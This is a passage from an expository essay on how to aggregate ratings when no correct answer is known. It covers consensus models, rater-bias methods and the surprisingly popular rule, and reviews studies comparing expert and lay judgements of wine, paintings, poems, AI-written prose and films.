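The first panel clearly fails the check. The second and third would pass with a threshold of 3 but fail with 4. The last would easily pass with either, even though it is just as divided as the others, because a small minority with different taste doesn't produce enough agreement of its own to change the ratio much. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, offer another way to judge whether the theory fits, but the organiser should also check whether people with a competence near 0 agree with one another, since those who do are probably not guessing.

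The ratio cannot reveal that two groups have opposite tastes. Suppose the lay raters approve every wine the experts reject and reject every wine the experts approve. One pattern then explains the whole table, with positive competences for one group and negative ones for the other, and the ratio is as high as it can be. The negative competences reveal the split, which is why Romney and colleagues require all competences to be positive.

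Once the organiser has found two groups, she can analyse them separately. If she doesn't know who belongs to which, she can use a model like Gürkan and Suchow's, which allows for several answer keys and estimates which one each rater follows. They tested it on judgements including humour, leadership and the healthiness of foods. Their model also learns from descriptions of the items, so it can predict how each group would rate a new item. On her panel of seven, such a model should ideally find five fairly competent lay raters and two very competent experts, with each group following its own key. This describes the panel much better, but she still has to decide whose key to use for the medals.

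Some later work makes competence even more clearly relative to the rest of the panel. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' alignment with different cultures, divides each respondent's score by a value close to the highest in the sample. A score of 1 then means that a respondent matches the consensus about as well as the highest-scoring respondents do, even if none of them match it closely.

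### Allowing for strictness, bias and noise

Cultural consensus theory assumes that a rater who doesn't know the answer is equally likely to say yes or no, but real judges may be lenient or strict. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates two error rates for each rater instead of a single competence score. They illustrated it with anaesthetists' assessments of whether patients were fit for a general anaesthetic.

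In a wine competition, a computer would start with the majority verdict on whether each wine deserves a medal, and treat it as a provisional answer. It would then count how often each judge said yes to the wines that provisionally deserve a medal, and how often to the others. It would use these rates to recalculate the probability that each wine deserves a medal, then use the new probabilities to recalculate the rates, and repeat both steps until the numbers barely change.

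Suppose a lenient judge says yes to 90% of deserving wines and 40% of undeserving ones, while a strict judge says yes to 60% and 10%. If half the wines deserve medals, both judges are right 75% of the time, so a single measure of accuracy would not distinguish them. But a yes from the lenient judge raises the probability that a wine deserves a medal from 50% to only 69%, while a yes from the strict judge raises it to 86%. A no from the lenient judge lowers the probability more than a no from the strict judge, because the lenient judge says no less often.

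The method assumes that each wine really belongs in one of the two categories and that the judges' mistakes are independent. It also relies on the majority's ratings to identify which category is which. If most of the judges consistently preferred the faulty wines, the method would label those wines as deserving and assign the lowest error rates to the judges who liked them most.

Dawid and Skene's method deals with categories, whereas most wine judges give scores. Carayol and Jackson (2021), in *Finding the Wise and the Wisdom in a Crowd*, treat each score as the sum of three parts:

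score = the wine's quality + the judge's bias + noise

A judge's bias is a tendency to score everything high or low. In the simplest case, where every judge scores every wine, the method averages the scores for each wine and estimates each judge's bias from how far their scores tend to be above or below those averages. It estimates how noisy each judge is from the scatter that remains. It then removes the biases and averages the scores again, giving less weight to noisier judges.

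Carayol and Jackson applied this method to the Paris reds but not the whites, whose data had known problems. They estimated that the restaurateur Raymond Oliver was the most accurate judge and the sommelier Christian Vanneque the least, so Oliver's scores counted about six times as much as Vanneque's. Stag's Leap, from California, had beaten Château Montrose by 14.14 points to 13.64 on the original averages, but Montrose led by 13.93 to 13.89 on the new estimates. The three judges who strongly preferred Stag's Leap were the noisiest, so their large margins counted for less.

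A lead of 0.04 on a 20-point scale is far too small to settle which wine should have won. The weights are also open to question, because each judge scored each wine only once and the method can't separate inconsistency from private taste. Vanneque's scores may have been erratic or may have reflected an unusual taste that he would have shown again the next day. Carayol and Jackson acknowledge this kind of limit, and say that a reviewer with low accuracy might still have good taste in some other sense.

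They define "quality" as the average score that an infinite number of people would give, once individual biases had cancelled out. Estimating this is useful if the organiser wants to predict what most people will think, but she has to say which people she means, because wedding guests would probably give a different average from sommeliers.

Their method can also treat one critic as two raters. The model fitted a much larger set of ratings, by 19 critics of Bordeaux wines, significantly better when each critic had separate biases for the region's Left and Right Banks, so some of what had looked like noise was a stable preference. Robert Parker leaned towards the Right Bank and Jancis Robinson towards the Left, which is consistent with their quarrel over Château Pavie.

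Dawid and Skene repeat the weighting until the estimates stop changing. Carayol and Jackson warn against this because a judge with a high weight pulls the averages towards his own scores, which makes him look more accurate and raises his weight further in the next round. The process can end with one judge who appears to make no errors, because the method has taken his scores as the true qualities.

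### Asking raters what other people will say

All these methods trust the majority to some extent, so a popular but mistaken answer will usually win. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives a way to overrule the majority without knowing the correct answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give the same one. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

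One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, since it is the state's best-known city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to say yes. Suppose 65% of people say yes, but people predict on average that 75% will. Then 35% say no, more than the predicted 25%, so the rule correctly picks no.

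The method works on a single question, so it would suit an organiser who has only one pair of wines to compare. Cultural consensus theory needs a series of questions, as *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out in developing a fuller model from people's predictions about one another.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art. Across all the tests, it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. In the art test, art professionals and students guessed the market prices of 90 twentieth-century works. The majority too often called expensive works cheap. People who recognised a valuable work could expect to be outnumbered, so the rule could select their answer even when they lost the vote. It correctly identified some of the expensive works that the majority had missed.

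A dealer can look up a price, so the test shows that the rule can find a fact about the market that most people get wrong. It doesn't show that the rule can identify good art. If the organiser applied it to the twenty-five tasters, it would probably favour the experts, but for a doubtful reason. Suppose the twenty lay people choose wine B and predict that 95% of the group will do the same. The five experts choose A but predict that 80% will choose B, because they have met lay drinkers before. A wins because it gets 20% of the votes, more than the average prediction of 8%.

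This would be the right result if the experts knew something about the wines that the lay people had missed. But any minority that knows it is unusual could win the same way. Five people who love vinegary wine would choose the vinegary one and correctly predict that hardly anyone else would. The minority in the Pennsylvania question expects to be outnumbered because other people lack a piece of information, whereas a minority in a question of taste may expect it only because other people like something else.

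| Method | What it assumes in place of a correct answer | When it can mislead an organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural consensus theory | One answer key, which everyone knows to some extent | Her raters follow two keys |
| Gürkan and Suchow's model | One answer key for each group | She takes the largest group's key to be the right one |
| Dawid and Skene's method | One true category for each wine, and independent mistakes | Most judges make the same mistake |
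| Carayol and Jackson's method | The average score of a very large population | A steady but unusual taste passes for noise |
| The surprisingly popular rule | People who know better can predict what everyone else will say | A minority knows that its taste is unusual |

### How far agreement tracks accuracy

There is good evidence that people who agree more with others also know more, at least where researchers can check. In *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) asked 70 undergraduates to rank things, such as American presidents by date and countries by size. They then estimated each student's expertise using only the agreement between the students' rankings. These estimates correlated with accuracy at between 0.78 and 0.95 on five of the six knowledge tasks, and at 0.56 on the sixth, ranking the world's largest cities.

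The students also predicted how National Football League teams would finish the season and the order in which contestants would leave a television show, where the correlations were 0.72 and 0.40 respectively. The students' ratings of their own knowledge were a much worse guide to competence on nearly every task. An organiser who can't check her raters' answers would therefore do better to judge their competence by how much they agree than by how they rate themselves.

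Cultural consensus theory has passed similar tests. When Romney and colleagues applied it to two university exams, its estimates of competence correlated at 0.98 and 0.89 with those from the answer keys. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* (1997) applied it to readings of elbow X-rays and compared the results with what doctors learned later. The theory accurately estimated both the readers' competence and the diagnoses when the readers were highly competent, even if some were biased towards one answer.

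Agreement can indicate competence in these cases because people who know an answer have a common reason to give it, while people who don't know tend to guess differently. The anthropologist James Boster found a hint of this when he asked Aguaruna people in Peru to name the varieties of manioc growing in their gardens. Those who agreed most with other people also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, as would be expected if they knew the names well.

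Weiss and Shanteau, who devised the CWS index of consistency and discrimination, object to using consensus as the test of expertise because people can agree on a mistake. Romney and colleagues' data include an example. With all 41 students, their method got only one question wrong, which asked whether the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton. Most of the students said yes, but the star was Kirk Douglas. They shared this mistake because Richard Burton had starred in other epics of the period and his name was easy to confuse with the right one.

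Wine raters have many more ways to make the same mistakes. Most lay people may like sweetness in a small sip, whether or not they would like a whole bottle. Experts may have studied under the same teachers and read the same critics. They may also copy one another, in which case many matching choices may reflect few separate opinions, as with the download counts in the Music Lab. Every method in the table would rate highly the five experts whose school taught them to reward heavy oak.

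An organiser can't remove this problem with a better formula, but she can choose raters who are less likely to share their mistakes. If judges who trained in Bordeaux, Adelaide and Napa agree about a wine without talking to each other, a quirk of one school is unlikely to explain their agreement.

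## Finding out where expert and lay verdicts part, and why

If a panel follows two answer keys, the organiser should first check whether the experts and lay people rank the wines differently or only mark more or less strictly. Suppose the experts score three wines 12, 14 and 16, and the lay people score them 15, 17 and 19. The lay people are three points more generous, but both groups would give the gold medal to the same wine. If the lay people had scored the wines 16, 14 and 12 instead, the two groups would have the same average but would give the medal to different wines.

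### Price and blind liking in wine

*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) found both kinds of difference in 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States. The 506 tasters rated 523 wines, priced from $1.65 to $150 a bottle, as bad, okay, good or great. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew anything about the wines except their colour. The researchers counted tasters as experts if they had some training, such as a sommelier course, which is a much lower bar than judging at a competition. About 12% of the tasters qualified.

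The researchers coded the ratings from 1 to 4 and fitted a line to each group:

untrained tasters: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price)

trained tasters: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln(price)

Because price enters as a logarithm (ln), doubling it changes the predicted rating by the same amount at $5 as at $50. For a $10 wine, the lines predict a rating of 2.23 from untrained tasters and 2.10 from trained ones. For a $100 wine, they predict 2.12 and 2.30. Trained tasters therefore rated cheap wine lower and expensive wine higher than untrained tasters did.

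These differences are small. On a 100-point scale, a tenfold rise in price lowers an untrained taster's predicted rating by about four points and raises a trained taster's by about seven. Price and training together account for about 0.5% of the variation in the ratings, so an organiser who knew both could predict very little about one person's rating of one wine.

The evidence that the two slopes differ is fairly strong, since chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 2% of the time. The evidence that trained tasters enjoy expensive wine more is weaker, since chance alone would produce a slope as large as theirs nearly 10% of the time. Goldstein and colleagues called the trained tasters' slope positive in the abstract of an earlier working paper, but only "non-negative" in the published version.

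The disagreement remained when the researchers dropped the cheapest and the most expensive tenth of the data, leaving wines that cost $6 to $15. The slopes even became steeper. Between $6 and $15, the untrained tasters' predicted rating fell by about six points out of 100, while the trained tasters' rose by about seven. The price at which the two lines cross also fell, from about $26 to about $12, so neither figure gives an organiser a reliable threshold above which trained tasters rate wines higher than untrained tasters do.

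### Liking a painting and judging it better

Hawley-Dolan and Winner (2011), in *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art*, tested museum visitors' common remark that a child could have painted an abstract picture. They paired each of 30 paintings by abstract expressionists with a similar-looking painting by a child, an ape, a monkey or an elephant. They asked 32 studio-art students and 40 psychology students which painting in each pair they liked more and which was the better work of art.

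Both groups chose the artists' paintings more often than chance, typically 60% to 70% of the time according to *A child couldn't paint that* (Yong, 2011). They did so more often when asked which painting was better than when asked which they liked. A blog post, *What's behind abstract art* (2011), reports that the art students liked the artists' painting more 62% of the time and the others 56%, but that the two groups were very similar when they judged which painting was better. If these figures are right, the groups differed mainly in what they liked, and an organiser who had asked only about liking would have overestimated how far they disagreed about quality.

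The psychology students still liked the child's or animal's painting more in 44% of the pairs. We shouldn't count those choices as mistakes, because Hawley-Dolan and Winner asked about liking and quality, not about who painted each picture, which is a matter of fact. Their results show that untrained people share some of the art world's preferences. The art students were also undergraduates, averaging about 20 years old, so a comparison with curators might have shown a wider gap.

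The researchers put labels on some of the pairs, either correct or reversed. Reversed labels didn't make either group less likely to choose the artist's painting, but correct labels made the psychology students more likely to judge it better. The researchers told HuffPost (2011) that students who chose a Rothko tended to call it intentional or planned, whereas those who chose a child's or animal's painting tended to mention its colours or brush strokes. Winner (2018) later worked with an art historian on a list of six qualities that might identify the artists' paintings, including this sense of intention. The art and psychology students seem to have responded to some of the same features of the paintings, which would explain why they differed so little.

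### Ratings of poems and stories

Experts and lay people may be much further apart on other kinds of work. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, examined ratings of poems. In this technique, raters score how creative each work is, without conferring and without a definition of creativity. The average ratings of ten experts correlated at only 0.22 with those of about a hundred non-experts. Averaging over a hundred people removes most of their individual inconsistency, so the correlation is this low because the non-experts as a group favored different poems than the experts did.

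In a similar comparison of short stories by students, expert and novice ratings correlated at 0.71, although the novices agreed with one another much less than the experts did. One possible reason for the difference from poems is that readers can follow a story without special knowledge, while poems depend more on learned conventions. But the comparisons used different raters as well as different works, so this is only a guess.

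Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, ranked 90 poems by where they had appeared in print. The best set of non-expert ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with this ranking, compared with 0.87 for a language model, Claude 3 Opus. Where a poem appears depends on what editors accept, so the ranking, which the researchers call a ground truth, is itself a set of expert verdicts. The model may have matched the ranking so well because it had learned what such editors publish.

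### Trained writers and lay readers on the same passages

The most detailed comparison of expert and lay verdicts on writing is Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026). They recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or recent graduates of leading American Master of Fine Arts programmes, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, such as Virginia Woolf and Sally Rooney. For each author, the writers received twenty sample passages, a description of the style, and a summary of what the new passage should contain. Three language models widely used at the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same material as a prompt. This produced 150 pairs of passages, each pair with the same content, one written by a person and one by a model.

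The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the collected books of each of 30 living authors. They compared its passages with the writers' passages in 90 more pairs. Three experts and five lay judges assessed each pair without knowing who or what had written either passage, and each group's verdict was its majority vote. The 131 lay judges were college-educated people from the United States and Britain. All the judges chose the better-written passage and, in a separate task, the one closer to the original author's style.

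| Question and type of model | Pairs in which experts chose the human passage | Pairs in which lay judges chose the human passage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Style, prompted models | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Quality, fine-tuned model | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Style, fine-tuned model | 18.9% | 20.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, lay judges consistently preferred AI writing. On quality, they did prefer the fine-tuned model's passages, choosing them in 62 of 90 pairs. But they chose the prompted models' passages in only 84 of 150 pairs, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The caption to the paper's chart more accurately describes this result as no clear preference.

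The experts' reversal is less certain than their original preference. They chose the fine-tuned model's passage in 56 of 90 pairs, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in forty. But GPT-4o's win rate among the experts rose sharply, from 12% when prompted to 62% after fine-tuning. The lay judges' verdicts on GPT-4o did not change significantly.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed clichés, awkward phrases and ornate language that had put the experts off. If so, the groups disagreed about the prompted models because these faults bothered the experts but hardly mattered to the lay judges, and they disagreed much less once the faults were gone. An organiser could test this more directly by having an editor remove only the clichés from half the passages and checking whether the gap between the groups closes for those passages.

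### The reasons that each group gave

Every judge had to explain each choice in a few sentences and quote from the passages. The lay judges most often praised writing that flowed well, was well organised or was easy to follow. They called passages moving or beautiful, usually without saying what made them so. The experts wrote longer explanations, an average of 126 words against the lay judges' 79, and quoted the text more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives and how images served the theme, and they objected to passages that explained too much.

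Two lay judges noticed what an expert would notice but drew the opposite conclusion. In one pair, an expert praised a passage's idiosyncratic voice for revealing the character's humour and self-deprecation. A lay judge also noticed that the passage was conversational, but counted this against it because they had to reread the passage to follow it. Another lay judge complained about the long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for them.

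These explanations may not be the causes of the choices. People often fail to notice when someone swaps their choice between two texts, as in Wu's experiment, so they may not know much about why they chose it. Trained writers have also learned in workshops how to justify a preference, and may give a sophisticated reason for a simple reaction. When the researchers later interviewed 21 of the experts and told them which passages were by AI, one said they had been "looking primarily for just readability", which was the lay judges' criterion.

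The experts also agreed with one another more than the lay judges did. Corrected for chance, agreement about quality was between 0.41 and 0.67 among the experts and between 0.07 and 0.22 among the lay judges. Chakrabarty and Dhillon conclude that researchers should recruit experts for such tasks. But nobody judged the same pair twice, so the lay judges' disagreements may reflect settled tastes rather than carelessness. The experts may also have agreed because they had similar training.

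The same training creates a more serious problem with the comparison. The 28 experts who judged the passages had also written the human ones. Nobody judged their own work, but each expert judged the work of people who had been through similar programmes and done the same exercise. Several said in the interviews that these programmes encourage a particular kind of writing, and one added that students arrive having read the same books. The experts may therefore have preferred the human passages partly because they followed conventions the experts had also learned. Loyalty to human writers can't be the only reason, since the experts preferred the fine-tuned model's passages without knowing their source. But 82.7% may overstate how often editors, critics or writers with a different training would choose the human passage.

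### How far a reader's type follows expertise

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) try to describe readers by what they value, without using their qualifications. They pooled five collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of themes and how much the mood changes. Their starting point is a simple model in which a reader's verdict is a weighted sum of such features:

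verdict = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

Suppose story A scores 4 for ease of reading and 8 for variety of themes, while story B scores 8 and 3. A reader who weights ease at 0.8 and variety at 0.2 values A at 4.8 and B at 7.0. A reader with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 values A at 6.8 and B at 4.5. The two readers agree on both stories' scores but prefer different stories because they weight ease and variety differently.

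The researchers estimated each reader's priorities by training a small model to predict which of two stories that person had rated higher and checking which features the model relied on. When they sorted the readers into two groups by these priorities, most of the critics and professional writers fell into one group and most of the lay readers into the other. Readers in the mostly expert group gave more weight to variety of themes, rhythm and changes of mood, while those in the mostly lay group gave more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability.

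In one collection, lay readers tended to prefer the AI stories, which had longer and more complicated sentences than the human ones but scored as easier on a readability test based on the number of syllables in the words. This result fits poorly with the complaint about the imitation of Wallace, and suggests that "lay readers like simple writing" is too crude a summary to help an organiser.

The link between type and expertise is also weaker than it looks, because each of the five collections used only one kind of reader. The critics and the lay readers read different stories and scored them on different forms. The critics in one collection compared GPT-4 with the established novelist Patricio Pron, while the lay readers in another compared a much smaller model with average writers. Marco and colleagues point out that the pattern appears across very different collections, but since the kind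 of reader changes with the collection, we can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. The literature students provide better evidence, because they all rated stories from the same collection but still split between the two types. An organiser who assigned them to a type by their degree would misclassify many of them.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, studied whether expressions are original and whether they make sense in context. They had 26 professional writers mark expressions in passages by people and by AI. They then used the language model GPT-5 to count original expressions and ones that didn't fit their context in pairs of other passages, and checked whether these counts predicted which passage people had preferred.

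Experts tended to prefer the passage with more original expressions, and so did the online crowd, but more weakly. The crowd also tended to reject passages with expressions that didn't fit, while the number of these made no detectable difference to experts. Saakyan and colleagues suggest that the two groups may differ in how they identify such expressions.

The evidence for this difference is thin. Chance could explain the gaps between the two groups in the estimated effects of ill-fitting expressions and of originality. An effect that is statistically significant for the crowd but not for the experts doesn't show that the groups differ. GPT-5 was also poor at finding the ill-fitting expressions that the writers had marked. The experts had compared people's writing with AI writing, while the crowd had compared one AI with another. The professional writers hardly ever called an expression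 original if it made no sense in context, so experts probably do care about sense.

### Finer perception or different criteria

Experts and lay people may disagree because experts notice things that lay people miss. This is hard to distinguish from a difference in criteria, as the weighted sum illustrates. Suppose a third reader has the same weights as the reader who preferred story A, 0.3 for ease and 0.7 for variety, but can't detect how varied the themes are and gives both stories a 5 for variety. His totals are 4.7 for A and 5.9 for B, so he chooses B, just like the reader who cares mostly about ease. An organiser who sees only their choices can't tell that the third reader would switch to A if somebody showed him what he had missed.

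Finer perception probably explains some disagreements about wine, since experts in New Zealand described a Chardonnay's smell more accurately than social drinkers did. But Goldstein and colleagues cite experiments by Roman Weil that seem to count against this explanation. In one, people tasted three glasses of wine, two from one vintage and one from another, where one vintage was good and the other bad. They picked the odd glass 41% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Those who picked correctly were about as likely to prefer the bad vintage as the good one, which suggests that drinkers who can taste the difference still don't share the experts' preference.

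But most of those people had probably tasted no difference. If 12 people in 100 could really pick out the odd glass and the other 88 guessed, about 29 of the guessers would be right by luck, giving the observed total of 41. Those 29 would have no reason to prefer either vintage, so even if all 12 preferred the good one, only about 65% of the 41 would. Weil's result makes it less likely that all 12 did, but it is much weaker evidence about their preferences than it appears. In a better test, each person would try to pick out the odd glass several times, and only those who kept succeeding would then say which wine they preferred.

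The writing study gives more reason to think that the two groups used different criteria, because some lay judges described the same features as the experts but disliked them. However, the researchers picked out only a few such examples, and many other lay judges may have missed what the experts saw. An organiser could test this by pointing out a passage's narrative voice to the lay judges and asking them to choose again.

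### Boredom and familiarity

Experts have also encountered far more works than lay people have, which could change what they like even if both groups started out perceiving and valuing the same things. A phrase becomes a cliché only for somebody who has read it many times. All 28 experts in the writing study had taught writing, and one regularly edited high-school essays, so they may have been tired of phrases that still seemed fresh to the lay judges. The same could be true of a wine judge who has tasted hundreds of sweet, oaky reds. If this explanation is right, experts' verdicts are a poor guide for people who haven't grown tired of the same things.

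Familiarity can also work the other way. People tend to like something more after meeting it repeatedly, even without learning anything about it, which psychologists call "mere exposure". James Cutting (2003), in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure*, counted how often Impressionist paintings appeared in books in his university's library and found that people tended to prefer the ones that appeared more often. During a psychology course, he then showed students the lesser-known paintings for a couple of seconds each, without comment, about four times as often as the well-known ones. By the end of the course, the students no longer preferred the well-known paintings.

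If a few seconds on a screen can have this effect, critics may admire the famous paintings partly because they keep seeing them. This would also weaken the test of time that Hume relied on, since a work that becomes famous early gets more exposure for centuries.

In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Aaron Meskin and colleagues (2013) objected that the paintings Cutting used were all reasonably good. Perhaps his students were learning to appreciate them, and would not have come to like bad paintings. The researchers therefore showed students works by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom critics generally despise, and by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The more often the students had seen a painting by Kinkade, the less they liked it. Seeing a painting by Millais more often had no such effect.

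Exposure alone therefore can't easily explain experts' tastes, because more exposure would then have raised Kinkade's ratings too. The result fits Hume's remark that some showy works please only at first. It also fits boredom, if people run out of interesting things to see in Kinkade's pictures sooner. But the experiment compared only two painters, who differ in period, subject and technique, so quality may not have made the difference. The researchers also had to rely on existing opinion to decide which painter was bad. A stronger experiment would use many painters and have people who didn't know the hypothesis choose the good and bad works.

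### Status

Experts may also prefer certain works because admiring them sets experts apart, as Bourdieu argued. Blind tasting doesn't rule this out, because a trained taster who has learned that expensive reds taste of new oak can recognise the oak and respond to its association with expense. Goldstein and colleagues mention evidence that a high score from Robert Parker raises the price of Bordeaux, so trained tasters who prefer expensive wines may partly be agreeing with critics whose standards they have absorbed.

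The psychology students chose the artists' paintings almost as often as the art students did, even with the labels reversed. If status explained everything, we would expect a wide gap wherever one kind of work has more prestige. Behavioral Scientist's *You Can't Ape It* reports a later series of experiments in which untrained viewers again tended to prefer the artists' works. Nobody had told these viewers which work had more prestige, so they had little to gain by pretending.

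The interviews show that status affected how the writers responded after the judging. One said that "you want to always be picking the person", and was more disappointed by their own choices of AI writing than by other people's. Some began to value writing for the author's intentions and experience instead of for the text. They may have been recognising something they had always valued, or adopting a new standard because the old one had led them to choose a machine's writing. An organiser could tell which only by asking them about their standards before the judging.

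### Observations that would separate the explanations

The five explanations predict different results if the organiser changes one thing at a time.

| Explanations to separate | What the organiser does | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Finer perception and different criteria | She teaches lay raters to spot a feature that experts mention, and checks blind that they can do it | If they now side with the experts, they had been missing it. If they can spot it but keep to their choice, they weigh it differently |
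| Finer perception and boredom | She retests experts after a long break from a style they marked down | If they like it more, they were probably bored. A break shouldn't make them perceive less |
| Finer perception and mere exposure | She shows lay raters unfamiliar works many times without comment, then tests how well they tell similar works apart | If liking rises even among those who can't tell the works apart, exposure is enough to explain it |
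| Finer perception and status | She has experts rate some works privately and others in front of colleagues | If they are kinder to prestigious styles in front of colleagues, status plays a part |
| Different criteria and boredom | She serves an oaky wine to some experts among other oaky wines, and to others among unoaked ones | If only those who have had many oaky wines mark it down, they are bored. If everyone does, oak counts against it by their criteria |
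| Different criteria and mere exposure | She repeatedly shows experts works that break their stated rules | If they come to like the works without changing their rules, exposure is influencing them |
| Different criteria and status | She tells half of the experts, truthfully, that a style has become popular with the public | If those experts rate it lower than the others do, status is influencing them |
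| Boredom and mere exposure | She shows lay people the same works over several weeks | If they like the works less, they are becoming bored. If they like them more, exposure is winning them over |
| Boredom and status | She finds a style that these experts know to be popular but have hardly met | Boredom gives them no reason to dislike it, but status does |
| Mere exposure and status | She often shows experts obscure works with no names attached | If they come to like the works, exposure explains it better, because the works carry no prestige |

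More than one explanation may be true at once. Someone who tastes hundreds of reds will probably learn to notice more, pick up the trade's criteria and grow tired of sweetness over the same few years. The organiser should probably begin with the test that separates perception from criteria, because it is easy to run and the result affects what she does next. If the lay raters change their minds once they notice what they had missed, she can teach future raters to look for it. If they still prefer wine B, further training would only replace their taste with the experts'.

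These tests don't show whether training made the experts different. Goldstein and colleagues leave open whether their trained tasters acquired a new taste through training or signed up because they already tasted wine differently. To find out, the organiser would have to collect blind ratings from everyone on a course before and after it. If the future sommeliers already preferred the more expensive wines on the first day, the course didn't give them that preference.

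## Testing whether one group's ratings predict what the other will like

An organiser can find out whether experts' ratings are useful to other people without knowing why the two groups' tastes differ. She can record the experts' ratings of some wines, serve the wines to a lay drinker, and see whether he prefers the ones the experts rated higher. Of all the checks on a rating of quality, this is the closest to comparing a forecast with the weather, because which wines he likes is a fact about him.

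No adviser can predict the drinker's ratings perfectly, because he rates the same wine differently from day to day. If his ratings of the same wines on two days correlate at 0.50, predictions based on exact knowledge of his stable taste would correlate at only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.50) with either day's ratings. Even a perfect prediction would not show that liking is the right standard, so the test is for an organiser who has already decided to serve what people enjoy and wants to know whom to ask.

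She also needs to compare the experts with other lay people, who are cheaper to consult. If a neighbour's ratings predict the drinker's equally well, she has no reason to hire a sommelier.

### Bordeaux critics and the users of a wine app

Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds*. They combined ratings from 14 professional critics, some of them publications with several tasters, and 120 amateurs on Vivino, a wine-rating app. The ratings covered 1,978 Bordeaux labels, counting each vintage separately. Because some raters are stricter than others, the researchers converted each rating into the number of standard deviations above or below that rater's average.

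They then predicted each person's ratings with a method called k-nearest neighbours. To predict how much a drinker will like a wine, a computer finds the k people who have rated it and whose other ratings correlate most strongly with hers. It averages their ratings of the wine, giving more weight to those who resemble her more:

predicted rating = (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₖuₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here u is an adviser's rating of the wine, and w is the weight given to that rating. The weight is the correlation between the adviser's ratings and the drinker's, or zero if that correlation is negative.

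Suppose her two nearest advisers' ratings correlate with hers at 0.6 and 0.3. They rate one wine 1.0 and −0.5, so her predicted rating is (0.6 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 0.5)/0.9, or 0.5. They rate a second wine 0.2 and 0.8, which gives 0.4, so the method predicts that she will prefer the first. With equal weights, the predictions would be 0.25 and 0.5, and it would predict that she prefers the second.

To test the method, Analytis and colleagues hid ten of each person's wine ratings and used the rest to find advisers. They then counted how often the method picked the wine the person had rated higher in each of the 45 possible pairs of hidden wines. Guessing would be right half the time. They repeated the test 1,000 times, hiding different wines.

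Critics' ratings predicted the average amateur's preferences more accurately than other amateurs' ratings did, regardless of how many advisers the method used. The difference was more than 3 percentage points, or about one and a half more correct pairs out of 45. The single most similar critic outperformed a group of similar amateurs by more than one point. Adding more critics helped little, since critics mostly agree with one another.

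With five or more advisers, pooling critics and amateurs gave the best predictions, though the gain was small. With fewer than five, adding amateurs made the predictions worse than those from critics alone, probably because the method often treated chance agreement as similar taste. If two people with unrelated tastes have rated only six of the same wines, their ratings will correlate above 0.73 about one time in twenty. A drinker compared with more than a hundred such people would seem to match about six of them, but their ratings would not help predict which other wines the drinker would like.

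The averages hide differences between amateurs. Some got the best advice from the one or two critics most similar to them, and others from amateurs alone. This fits Cardebat and Livat's advice to look for the right expert, since they found that some of the five critics they studied consistently favoured wines from particular areas. The right expert isn't necessarily the most famous. The researchers measured how often the method would use each person's ratings if everyone had rated every wine. Jeff Leve, a Bordeaux specialist, came first among the critics, Jancis Robinson scored relatively low, and several amateurs scored higher than most of the critics.

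The researchers also used amateurs' ratings to predict what critics would like. Critics were easier to predict than amateurs, whichever method was used. Amateurs' ratings were the worst predictor of critics' ratings, but they still predicted them about as well as any method predicted amateurs' ratings.

### Film critics and film audiences

Film critics predicted a viewer's ratings no better than a randomly chosen viewer did, according to *Our taste in movies is highly idiosyncratic* (2017), New York University's account of a study by Pascal Wallisch and Jake Whritner. The researchers asked over 3,000 people how much they had liked films from a list of more than 200, and collected ratings from 42 critics and rating sites. Roger Ebert, perhaps the best-known American film critic, also did no better than a randomly chosen viewer.

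Earlier studies disagree on how strongly critics' and audiences' ratings correlate. Holbrook (1999), in *Popular appeal versus expert judgments of motion pictures*, found a modest positive correlation for films. Other studies listed by Analytis and colleagues, including some on Broadway shows and popular music, found correlations ranging from slightly negative to strongly positive. Jarrett (2009), in *Do professional movie critics evaluate films the same way*, describes a study in which professional critics rated films most harshly, followed by amateur critics and then students. Critics' strictness doesn't explain why the correlations vary, though, because strictness alone doesn't change the order of the films.

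Taste in films may also change. Stephen Follows, who analyses film industry data, finds that the gap between critics' and audiences' scores has grown over two decades, partly because more releases are in genres on which the two often disagree. A critic whose ratings predicted what audiences liked in 2000 may therefore need testing again.

### Consistency and resemblance

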